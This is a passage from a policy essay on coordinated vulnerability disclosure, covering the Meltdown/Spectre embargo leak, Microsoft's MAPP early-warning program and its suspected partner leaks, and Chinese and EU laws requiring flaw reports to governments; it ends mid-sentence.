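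On New Year's Day, a blogger with a few free hours and, by their own account, no great interest in security pieced the clues together. python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018) starts from Corbet's article and the urgency of the work, which seemed far too great for a defense against only the lesser attack. The change also made one simple command run 50% slower on a recent AMD chip. The new code turned on only when it detected an affected processor, as an earlier Linux fix for a faulty Pentium chip had done, so the blogger concluded that the flaw was in the hardware. Test versions of Windows had begun to include the same change in November. People at Intel, Amazon and Google were receiving the patch emails, which suggested that the flaw endangered cloud computing. Anyone could see who received these emails. One message from December 4, *x86/mm/kpti*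 (2017), went to people at Amazon, Intel, Arm and Graz, among others.

The blogger also noticed that someone had removed comments from the code and that the main documentation file was missing. These gaps, an example of the clumsy concealment Bostrom warned about, made the patches look less like ordinary work.

From all this, the blogger identified the right part of the computer but wrongly guessed that the problem was a new form of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data by disturbing neighboring cells in a memory chip.

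AMD engineer Tom Lendacky had already supplied the missing clue in late December. He told the kernel mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the protection, because their design "does not allow memory references, including speculative references," to reach protected data in the relevant circumstances. AMD had good reason to tell developers this, since the fix would have slowed its chips for no benefit. But readers could infer from the word "speculative" which feature of Intel's processors to suspect.

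On January 2, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) connected Lendacky's remark with a blog post from the previous July, in which the researcher Anders Fogh described trying to read the kernel's memory through speculative execution. Fogh had failed, but he had found that the processor kept speculating when it should have been blocked. The Register suggested that Intel's chips might carry out a forbidden read before checking whether it was allowed. The article labeled this as speculation, but it was essentially correct. It also reported that Amazon had told cloud customers to expect a major security update that Friday, and that Microsoft had scheduled restarts of its Azure cloud for January 10, the day after the planned publication.

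The Register identified the flaw using only public information. People could tell from the fix that something was being kept secret, and a company inside the embargo then hinted at what it was. Willison found it "pretty amazing" that so many companies had kept quiet until a week before the deadline. Manion told the Senate that public information had started to appear in November and that, in his experience, a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

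The Register had worked out Meltdown but did not describe Spectre. The companies had planned to announce the flaws together, and on January 3 Google published the details of all three. Fortune (2018) reported the next day that Spectre still had "no clear solution." Announcing Spectre later might have given the companies a little more time to work on it, but once researchers knew that speculative execution could leak secrets, many would have started looking for other ways to exploit it.

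### What the early end cost

Some companies with early notice were nearly ready. Amazon said on January 3 that it had protected all but a small single-digit percentage of its main cloud service and would finish within hours. Others had counted on having until January 9. According to an industry account quoted by All About Circuits, many people working on patches were still testing them when the news broke.

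Many of the updates caused new problems. Manion gave the Senate a partial list:

- Intel's microcode made some computers unstable.
- A Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting.
- Changes to Windows broke some antivirus programs, which in turn could interfere with later security updates.
- Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Server 2008 mistakenly let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it repaired.

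In January Intel withdrew its updates for two families of processors and asked computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called Intel's Linux patches "pure garbage" (ITPro, *Linus Torvalds blasts Intel's Meltdown/Spectre patch as "pure garbage"*).

Six more days would probably not have prevented most of this. Intel had sent out the first microcode on December 24 and didn't identify the cause of the restarts until well into January. After mid-February, Microsoft's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices* still described microcode updates as "not yet broadly available." Manion blamed the complexity of the repair and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. Going by Intel's memo, computer makers were due to get only 41 of the planned 222 days, so they lost far more time by being told late than through the leak, which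 cut the 41 days to 35.

The public also got contradictory advice. US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, suggested replacing affected processors. Experts called this unfeasible, and Intel did not expect to sell redesigned chips until later that year. The Register had estimated that the patches would slow computers by 5% to 30%. Schneier, in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, wrote that the 30% figure seemed to apply only to certain cloud servers and that owners of personal computers would barely notice a slowdown.

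People also disagreed about whether to install the updates. In its January 31 letter, Intel recommended that everyone install security updates as soon as they became available, although it had just withdrawn some of its own. Manion told the Senate in July that individual users might gain little from the Meltdown and Spectre updates, and that operators of industrial and safety-critical systems should not install them without significant testing.

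### Lawmakers ask who should have been told

On January 24, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the letter, quoted by GeekWire, they accepted that early disclosure can help attackers, but argued that no company or sector can protect its users in isolation, and that this raised "serious questions" about embargoes in general. They cited DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, whose security chief had complained that Intel's strict embargo had "significantly limited our ability" to understand the potential impact.

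None of the seven companies had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws before January 3, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. They all described the process as standard industry practice. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned 12 organizations and held a hearing in July. According to MeriTalk, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said only IBM reported having contacted the US government before publication.

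Some operating system developers had heard nothing either. Theo de Raadt leads OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its emphasis on security. In Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*, he complains that only "Tier-1" companies received advance information and calls the result "selective disclosure." Manion said that coordinators sometimes leave out a vendor whose policy does not permit a long embargo, or tell it only shortly before publication, but he did not know whether that had happened here.

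Senators were angriest that some Chinese companies had known before the US government did. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018), citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote to companies in February that "a handful of Chinese customers" had received early notice. In an ethics case study, Santa Clara University names Huawei, Alibaba and Lenovo. Senator Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable" that Intel had notified customers, including Chinese ones, for seven months before it told the US government (Bay News 9, 2018).

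Seven months is probably an overstatement. According to Intel's memo, the company first notified computer makers five weeks before publication, though some cloud companies may have heard earlier. In its letter, the committee asked whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws, but gave no evidence that one had. China did not require companies to report flaws to the government until 2021. The concern was still reasonable, because a government might get such information from a company without a formal rule.

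### Intel's defense and its weak point

Intel told the House committee that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. It first worked with a small group on the repairs, then gave certain customers just the information they needed to test and install them. It knew of no attacks. It had planned to brief governments before January 9, but the flaws leaked before it did so.

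The committee had asked specifically about hospitals and energy companies. Intel replied that the risk to most industrial control systems was low because an attacker has to run a program on the machine, and these systems generally don't run outsiders' programs. Intel argued that telling their operators early would have made a leak more likely without producing a fix any sooner.

Early notice can help even companies that cannot write the repair. A power company can't fix a processor or rewrite Windows, but it may need time to test an update before using it on a power grid, and early notice would let it plan for that. The chairmen of the two committees wrote that late notice to companies that must test patches extensively can "significantly increase the risks" (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

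Intel's argument fails for Linux developers, who had to write part of the repair. Kroah-Hartman said that the companies behind the main Linux distributions normally work on such flaws together, through the kernel's security team. This time Intel told SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical separately and would not let them talk to each other, according to Slashdot's *Intel Blocked Collaboration On Spectre/Meltdown Fixes, Says Linux Kernel Developer*. It never told Oracle, which also has its own version of Linux. Each company wrote a different fix. Kroah-Hartman (2018), in *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*, blamed the late notice to developers for delaying the fixes. He also pointed out that most of the world runs Linux kernels that don't come from these companies, so even a perfect repair from all of them would have left most users waiting for the public version.

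Intel named the CERT guide among the standards it had followed, but CERT/CC, which wrote the guide, thought Intel and its partners had been too cautious. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" overall but said its practices were "tuned too far" toward preventing early disclosure. CERT/CC would have told more vendors and other organizations, accepting a higher risk of a leak. Manion knew of no leaks by the US government's cyber emergency teams and only "a few" by organizations that CERT/CC had warned, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That record is encouraging, but most of those cases were much less interesting to outsiders than a flaw in nearly every computer. Manion's rule was that the more parties an embargo includes, the shorter it has to be.

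He was less certain about governments. They buy technology and regulate it, and a vendor that warns one government has to explain why it did not warn the others. A vendor might warn only governments it trusts to keep the secret and use it solely for defense. Microsoft already had a program that gave qualified governments five days' notice of disclosures. With Meltdown and Spectre, that notice would have come a day too late, because the news broke six days early.

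### Two sets of rules for choosing recipients

The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* now sets out the kernel developers' procedure for handling secret hardware flaws. A company that finds a flaw contacts a small team, currently Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner. The team, rather than the company, picks developers who know the affected code, and those developers can bring in others as needed. The company must list everyone else who knows or should know about the flaw, so that experts at different firms can work together. The company may object to an added expert who does not work for an organization on that list, but only for a compelling reason and within five working days, and the procedure treats no response as consent.

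These rules would have prevented much of what Kroah-Hartman complained about. Intel could not have kept SUSE's developers from talking to Red Hat's. python sweetness would have had no patches to read, because participants now work on an encrypted mailing list and in a private copy of the code. They may not use their employers' shared computers for testing. The team has no legal standing to sign nondisclosure agreements, so the developers pledge to keep the secret instead. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current case and to future ones.

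The procedure gives no advance notice to people who only install the fix, which everyone gets at the same moment. Kees Cook made this explicit in *Documentation*, an October 2023 amendment, after "a repeated misunderstanding" about the list's purpose. A small cloud company would therefore be no better prepared than DigitalOcean was in 2018, though its larger competitors would have no head start either, except for whatever their own developers learned while working on the fix. The procedure also tries to limit embargoes to the time the technical work requires, and companies should not extend them to suit a conference talk.

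The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, takes a broader view of who might need to know. It published its first guidelines for cases involving many parties in June 2017, the month Horn reported the flaws, so the companies had such advice from the start. The revised version, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), advises vendors to find out, before any emergency, whose components they use and who uses theirs. It also advises them to identify "peer" vendors that make similar products or build on the same component, because one vendor's published fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product. A vendor that can't identify everyone affected can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. The coordinator may also warn defenders "at appropriate times," which the kernel's procedure would not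 allow.

FIRST leaves the hardest choices to the parties. Its guidelines don't limit the number of recipients or settle which governments to include. Like the kernel developers, FIRST suggests that a group sharing secrets could expel members who leak them.

When too many vendors are involved to keep a secret reliably, FIRST suggests a limited public notice before the fix is ready. The notice can give the product, the worst possible damage and the date of the full announcement, but not the type of flaw or the code that will change. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, gave five days' notice of this kind in 2016 so that users could have staff ready. CERT/CC's advice against teasing weighs against such notices. For Meltdown, a notice would have revealed little beyond what python sweetness had already worked out by January 1, and it would have given DigitalOcean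 and US-CERT a few days to prepare.

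## Microsoft's early-warning program and its suspected leaks

Microsoft keeps a standing list of companies to warn, whereas Intel had to decide whom to warn about Meltdown and Spectre in the middle of a crisis. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security companies about flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the patches come out. These companies can't repair Windows, but their products run on many of the machines that need protection. Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak from the program, in 2012, and has investigated two suspected ones, in 2021 and 2025.

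### What partners receive and what they owe

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Before MAPP, criminals and security researchers raced each other on that day to work out the flaws from the patches, according to a 2021 Bloomberg article on TechCentral. Microsoft wanted the program to give defenders a head start. When it announced MAPP, Microsoft (2008) said that exploit code sometimes appeared within hours of an update.

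A MAPP partner receives technical details of the coming fixes, advice on detecting attacks and occasionally a proof of concept to test its product against. It uses these to write rules that detect and block attempts to exploit the flaws, then sends the rules to its customers' antivirus programs or network filters. The rules block attacks on systems that still have the flaws, so a bank that needs two weeks to test a patch can rely on them in the meantime.

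Many customers need that time. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a November 2026 post, reports that 38% of critical Patch Tuesday exposures stay unpatched for more than five days. The post advertises a Microsoft product for protecting machines during that delay, so the company has an interest in the number.

In return, Microsoft requires partners to sign a nondisclosure agreement, write their own protections and show that they can keep the data safe, according to its current list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Partners may not sell attack tools, and they must tell Microsoft about any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. A product that detects attacks without blocking them doesn't qualify. Ten days after each Patch Tuesday, partners comment on the information they got. After 30 days, they report which flaws they covered and supply data on how the protections performed.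 Microsoft therefore also learns about attacks on customers who use other companies' security products.

The protections' effectiveness is disputed. Errata Security's *The MAPP zero-day protection scam* (2012) accused vendors of writing rules that recognize only Microsoft's own proof of concept and would probably miss the exploits that attackers write later. If so, the program risks leaks while giving customers little protection. Partners' 30-day reports to Microsoft might show whether this is still true, but outsiders can't check them.

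### The leak that Microsoft confirmed

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later, it learned that a proof of concept was circulating publicly. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) acknowledged on Microsoft's behalf that its details appeared to match what the company had given MAPP partners before the release.

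The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which pays researchers for flaws and passes them on to vendors. ZDI quickly denied leaking the work. According to SecurityWeek, the public code contained markers that Microsoft's security response team used, which meant that the code had passed through Microsoft.

In May 2012, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies from the program for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft has not publicly named any other partner as the source of a leak. The announcement didn't explain whether the company had published the code, passed it to someone else or lost control of it.

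The visible damage was limited. Microsoft learned of the public code only after the patch was out, and the code could crash a computer but not take it over. Still, an attacker who had the code didn't need to study the patch, and most computer owners had had only two days to install it.

### The Exchange attacks of 2021

Microsoft Exchange is email software that many organizations run on their own servers. In January 2021, security researchers caught someone breaking into these servers through flaws that had no patch. Two groups detected the intruder, one on January 5 and the other on January 6, according to the security researcher Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*. DomainTools cites signs that the attacks went back to November 2020. At first the intruder chose targets carefully. Microsoft planned to release the patches on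 March 9.

The attacks suddenly multiplied at the end of February. Palo Alto Networks describes a rise in suspicious activity on February 27 and evidence that several groups were breaking in over the next two days. Microsoft released the patches early, on March 2. By Bloomberg's count, the attackers compromised more than 60,000 email systems. The security company ESET concluded that several groups had known the details of the flaws before the patches came out and so could not have learned them from the patches (HealthITSecurity's *APT Hackers Targeting Unpatched, On-Prem Microsoft Exchange Servers*).

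The Wall Street Journal, quoted in SecurityWeek's *WSJ*, offered a possible explanation. Microsoft had sent some MAPP partners a proof of concept on February 23, and tools from the wave of attacks that began around February 28 resembled it. Bloomberg's sources said that Microsoft told its top tier of partners earlier, around February 18, and that the inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Microsoft said it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, and that a partner who had leaked would face consequences (Gizmodo's *Microsoft Investigates Whether Leaked ‘Proof of Concept’ Attack Code Contributed to Exchange*). Microsoft appears never to have published a conclusion.

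A MAPP leak can't explain the January attacks, which came before either notice. It could explain the sudden growth in attacks in late February, but so could a decision by the first attackers to share their exploit or use it everywhere while it still worked. Weaver observed that they either knew a patch was coming or guessed. The resemblance between the tools suggests a leak, but any two programs that use the same flaw will have something in common. In 2012, Microsoft's watermarks had removed that doubt. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had used such watermarks in the past, but its sources didn't know whether the February code carried any.

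Some security experts thought the suspicion alone justified a change. Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021) urged Microsoft to immediately suspend the two tiers with the longest notice. It quoted Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero, who thought the program's net balance "favors attackers at the moment." Security expert Katie Moussouris suggested giving everyone the original 24 hours' notice again.

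Microsoft had reasons to keep its partners, including the Chinese ones. They protect customers in China, and Microsoft learns from their reports about attacks it might otherwise miss. Microsoft also made about 2% of its sales in China, and one consultant told Bloomberg that the company had to weigh access to that market against security. Bloomberg's sources expected Microsoft to limit what Chinese partners received but not to expel them. Four years later, when attackers attacked SharePoint, some partners were still getting up to two weeks' notice.

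### SharePoint and the three notices

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organization's documents. In mid-May 2025, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, demonstrated an attack on it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and won $100,000. The attack used flaws that affected servers organizations run themselves, not Microsoft's cloud version. Microsoft scheduled patches for July 8.

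ZDI, now part of the security company Trend Micro, organizes the contest. Its head of threat awareness, Dustin Childs, told Reuters that Microsoft had notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7 (Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025)). The earliest attempted attacks reported in Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) were also on July 7. The security company Check Point saw its first attempt that day, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*.

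The July 8 patches only partly fixed the flaws. Attackers got around them, and on July 20 Microsoft issued an emergency update (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025). By then the attacks had spread widely, and they eventually reached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*. Microsoft blamed two groups that it says work for the Chinese state and a third that it believed, with moderate confidence, to be based in China. The third group was installing ransomware by July 18.

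The three notices came 14 days, five days and one day before the patch. The Wire China reported that most partners got 24 hours' notice and that a small vetted group could get up to two weeks. An earlier version of Microsoft's FAQ describes a middle tier with five days' notice. Each notice therefore probably went to a different tier, and most partners would have heard nothing until July 7.

*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington policy institute FDD, says that Microsoft shared the information three times with participants "including Chinese companies." Nobody has publicly shown which tiers those companies were in, so this doesn't establish that they had two weeks' notice. A company in the lowest tier would have heard about the flaws on the day the attacks began.

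### How strong is the case for a leak?

Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the exploits. He didn't know who, but thought it reasonable to speculate about a company in China because many of the attempts came from there. His employer, ZDI, runs the contest where the flaw was first revealed. Experts who spoke to The Wire China also found it suspicious that the attacks began a day before the patch and that several groups attacked at once.

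The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 partners. Twelve of the 19 were publicly listed as supporting a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security runs. Information could therefore have traveled from a partner to the government, and perhaps on to attackers, but these ties don't show that it did in this case.

If attackers had found the flaws on their own, and the first attempt anyone noticed was equally likely to fall on any of the 53 days from mid-May to July 7, it would have fallen in the 14 days after the first notice about one time in four. If someone in the top tier had leaked the flaws and attackers had used them before the patch, it would always have fallen in those 14 days. The timing is therefore roughly four times as likely with that kind of leak as with independent discovery. The chance that there was a leak also depends on how often partners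 leak and how often attackers find such flaws themselves. Attackers who began searching after the contest would have needed some weeks, so a late first attempt is less surprising than an even spread over the 53 days would imply.

The chance that the first attempt would fall on July 7 itself is only one in 53, which seems to be much stronger evidence against the partners. But if the July 7 notice was the source, a partner had to pass on the information and an attacker had to use it within hours, which is possible, especially with a proof of concept. A leak from an earlier notice would have left more time, but it would not make July 7 more likely than any other day. July 7 is also only the first day on which somebody noticed an attempt, and attackers may have started sooner.

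Three other explanations deserve consideration, and more than one could be right.

The contest made it public in May that SharePoint had a flaw worth $100,000. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard, and attackers had more than seven weeks to look for the flaw before Microsoft patched it. They would have had little help by July 7, because the public screenshot of the attack and the technical details that followed it came later.

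The faulty patch explains much of what followed the July 7 attempts, but not the attempts themselves, because Microsoft hadn't released it yet. Once the patch was public, attackers could use patch diffing to look for a way around it. The Wire China describes a massive campaign on July 7, but Microsoft reports only attempts from that date, and Reuters linked the sweeping espionage campaign to the failed fix. Perfect secrecy in MAPP would not have protected customers who installed the July 8 update and believed they were safe.

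Attackers may also have found the flaws without help from the contest or the program, just as the first Exchange attackers must have managed without a MAPP notice. Microsoft's description of the groups is weak evidence both for and against this, since one group constantly scans other organizations' websites for weaknesses and another has usually relied on existing exploits. The number of groups doesn't show where the exploit came from either, because the first group to get it could have shared it with the others, whatever its source.

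A leak remains a good explanation for the first attempts, but the public evidence doesn't establish it, and it isn't needed to explain most of the later damage. In August 2025, Microsoft spokesperson David Cuddy declined to comment on the inquiry's findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause." TechRadar reported in *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems* that it had asked for an update and received no answer. Microsoft appears to have published no finding since.

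### The new tiers

In July 2025, Microsoft cut back what its early-warning program, MAPP, sends to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Cuddy said these partners would no longer get proofs of concept, only a general written description when the patch is released. The change is weaker evidence of a leak than FDD suggested when it wrote that the decision "appears to confirm" that Beijing was passing MAPP information to its hackers. Microsoft would have had good reason to do the same if it merely feared a leak, and the new rule depends on the law a partner lives under, not on anything the partner has done.

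Microsoft did not expel the Chinese partners as a group. Its program page still listed Alibaba, Baidu and several others in mid-2026. The current FAQ sorts all partners into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners under mandatory reporting laws; possibly all new partners |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such legal duty |
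| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections well |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

The FAQ is inconsistent about where new partners start. Its table of tiers puts all of them in Entry and reserves Entry+ for those with "a proven track record", but the text below the table says every new partner without a mandatory reporting duty starts in Entry+. A new security company in Canada, for example, can't tell whether it will get six hours' notice or 24. Under the FAQ, partners subject to reporting laws get their general information six hours before the patch, a little earlier than Cuddy had described.

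The earlier FAQ already had the 24-hour, five-day and invitation-only tiers, and it started every new partner at 24 hours. Microsoft has added only the six-hour tier and the rule that keeps partners with reporting duties in that tier. The current FAQ gives no lead time for Validate, so it is unclear whether its members still hear about some flaws two weeks ahead. In 2021, Bloomberg reported that they sometimes heard weeks ahead.

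### What a few hours or days are worth

Giving partners six hours' notice instead of 24 leaves 75% less time for a leak before the patch. It also reduces customers' protection, but how much depends on how fast partners and attackers work.

Suppose that a partner needs 30 hours to write a rule, test it and send it out, and that attackers need 12 hours from the patch's release to build an exploit. The Firefox experiment suggests that 12 hours is realistic for some flaws. With 24 hours' notice, customers get the rule six hours after the patch, before the attacks begin. With six hours' notice they get it 24 hours after the patch, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch has no protection for the last 12 of those hours. In general,

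hours without protection = hours the partner needs − hours of notice − hours the attackers need,

or zero if the result is negative. In this example five days' notice would protect customers no better than 24 hours', and it would give a leaker four more days.

A slower partner that needs four days to test a rule on all its products would leave customers exposed for 60 hours if it got 24 hours' notice, but not at all if it got five days'. Testing matters because a rule that mistakenly blocks legitimate traffic can shut down a business, just as an attack can. The case for the five-day tier therefore depends on how long good partners need. Microsoft is best placed to find out because it collects their reports, but its FAQ doesn't give the figure.

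Partners in the six-hour tier get less detail as well as less time. Without a proof of concept, they have to work out from a general description what an attack would look like and test their rules against a sample they build themselves. Many will probably have to wait for the patch and study it as attackers do. Their customers, including foreign companies in China that use Chinese security products, are less well protected as a result, whether or not their supplier leaked anything.

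As attackers get faster, advance notice becomes more valuable because partners have less time to prepare without it. Leaks also become more dangerous, since even one six hours before the patch may now give attackers enough time to build an exploit. Withholding the proof of concept should help, because a description leaves attackers more to work out, but that advantage will shrink as models get better at finding flaws from a hint.

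### What sorting partners by trust can't prevent

The tiers should make some leaks rarer and others less harmful. A partner that must report flaws to its government can now pass on only a general description, at most six hours before the patch is released. If Microsoft follows the version of its FAQ that starts new partners at six hours, they can't receive the most dangerous material as soon as they join. Partners in the higher tiers also risk losing their place if they break the rules.

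But the companies that Microsoft trusts most still get the longest notice, so a leak from one of them would do the most harm. Even a trusted company can have a dishonest employee or an insecure network. Security Conversations asked in 2008 what would happen if a rogue employee sold MAPP data to attackers, and later added the risks of spies inside security companies and of governments breaking into them. A former MAPP member told Bloomberg that many partners presumably have at least informal ties with the security services of their home countries. The question about mandatory reporting doesn't reveal these ties, and it relies partly on partners to declare their own obligations.

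In 2021, the US government sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Russian company and longtime MAPP partner, for helping Russian intelligence with hacking operations, and Microsoft then took it off the partner list. The sanctions don't show that the company leaked anything from MAPP, only that a partner's public business may reveal little about its other work.

Expulsion deters a partner only if Microsoft can identify the source of a leak. Microsoft identified one in 2012, when someone published code containing its markers, but even then it took about two months to name the company. Giving each partner a slightly different copy would make a careless leaker easier to identify, but a careful one could rewrite the code or pass on only the idea. Attackers who use a leaked flaw in secret also leave investigators little to compare. Since 2012 Microsoft has removed several companies for other reasons,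 such as US export controls, but it has publicly blamed none for a leak.

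## Laws that require companies to report flaws to governments

A company that promises a finder to keep a flaw secret may still be legally required to tell its government, a recipient the finder never chose. Microsoft limits this risk by giving security partners under such laws only six hours' notice, but a vendor that has to write a fix needs far longer. China's vulnerability rules of 2021 and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, whose reporting duties took effect in September 2026, differ greatly in what the vendor must report in the meantime.

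### China's two-day deadline

China's industry ministry, police ministry and internet regulator issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list them among the country's current rules. According to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021), the rules' stated aim is to standardize how people discover, report, repair and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks. They also forbid using flaws to endanger network security.

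The main duty falls on companies that provide hardware or software. According to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, it begins when a company discovers a flaw in its product or is told of one, so an email from an AI lab is enough to trigger it. According to Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the company must then check the flaw, assess the damage it could cause and repair it promptly. It must also report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier. It must also tell customers if they need to install something.

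The report has to name the product, model and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, possible harm and reach, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The deadline is the same whether or not a fix exists or anyone has exploited the flaw. If a phone maker needs 60 days to write a fix, the ministry will know about the flaw for 58 of them. A company that refuses to comply, or whose failure to comply has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000.

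It is less clear whether a company must report flaws in other companies' products. According to Duan and Xie, the rules only encourage outsiders to report what they find, and organizations that run networks must repair flaws but need not report them. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) interpret the duty as also covering products that a company only uses. They cite the case of Alibaba's cloud business. Regulators suspended a partnership with it in December 2021 because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, software that Alibaba had not written. After that, a cautious Chinese company would probably report such a flaw even if it thought the rules didn't require it.

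Researchers must normally wait to publish a flaw until the vendor has dealt with it. To publish earlier, they have to assess the case with the vendor and submit it to the industry and police ministries, which control publication. They may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools designed for attacks, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish. Much of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, including the requirement to publish protective advice together with the flaw.

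A ban on sharing unpublished flaws abroad is more unusual. It lets researchers tell a foreign vendor about a flaw in its own product, but they may not tell any other foreign organization or person. Someone in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American router can therefore warn its manufacturer, but can't ask CERT/CC to find and warn everyone else who uses the same code.

### Where the ministry's reports go

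Cary and Del Rosso used the rules and the membership lists of China's vulnerability databases to trace how a flaw reported by a vendor can reach Chinese intelligence. The industry ministry must share the reports it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, which is unrelated to CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon. CNCERT/CC runs a database that supplies partner organizations with information for their security services. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

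These documents show that the route exists, but not that anyone has used a particular reported flaw in an attack. In 2022 Microsoft observed Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

Other evidence concerns flaws from different sources. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws from its own database while its hackers used them. Companies gave flaws to that database voluntarily, and the two-day rule did not yet exist. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats from the Chinese security firm i-Soon that mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress,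 asserts that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The evidence that state hackers use the two-day reports is circumstantial, but a finder can't rule out such use or prevent it.

The reports could also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso point out that security companies with access to the reports can write detection rules before a patch exists, as Microsoft's partners do. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have this access. One foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received none of the reports others had made about those products.

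CNCERT/CC added a few hundred entries a year to its public list of flaws in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect the ministry isn't passing reports to the vendors, so the vendors don't release patches. They also suggest CNCERT/CC may be waiting for patches before it publishes.

### The EU's duty to report flaws under attack

The CRA's duty is much narrower. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report a flaw only if attackers are exploiting it. The legal test, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The manufacturer then reports in three stages.

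| Deadline | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after it learns of the exploitation | An early warning that lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after it learns of the exploitation | General information about the product, flaw and exploit, and any protective measures |
| 14 days after a fix or other protection is available | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

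EU law doesn't require a full description until users have some way to protect themselves. Earlier reports are mostly what Bostrom would call attention and idea hazards, whereas a Chinese report may contain enough technical detail to be a data hazard. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) acknowledges that in rare cases an unskilled attacker could build an exploit from an EU report alone, for example when the flawed version of a program differs only slightly from an earlier, safe version.

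Manufacturers file their reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes simultaneously to ENISA and a national response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that this team then passes the report to the teams in the other EU countries where the product is available. For a product sold throughout the EU, 27 teams and ENISA would receive the report. If each of these 28 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 3%. National product regulators also receive some of the information.

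The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer takes too long, the national teams may inform users instead. An embargo on an exploited flaw may therefore end before a patch is available.

The first national team may delay passing on a report, but it doesn't have to. Under the Commission's regulation, it must judge that sharing would do more harm than good and that limits on how the other teams handle the report would not be enough. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

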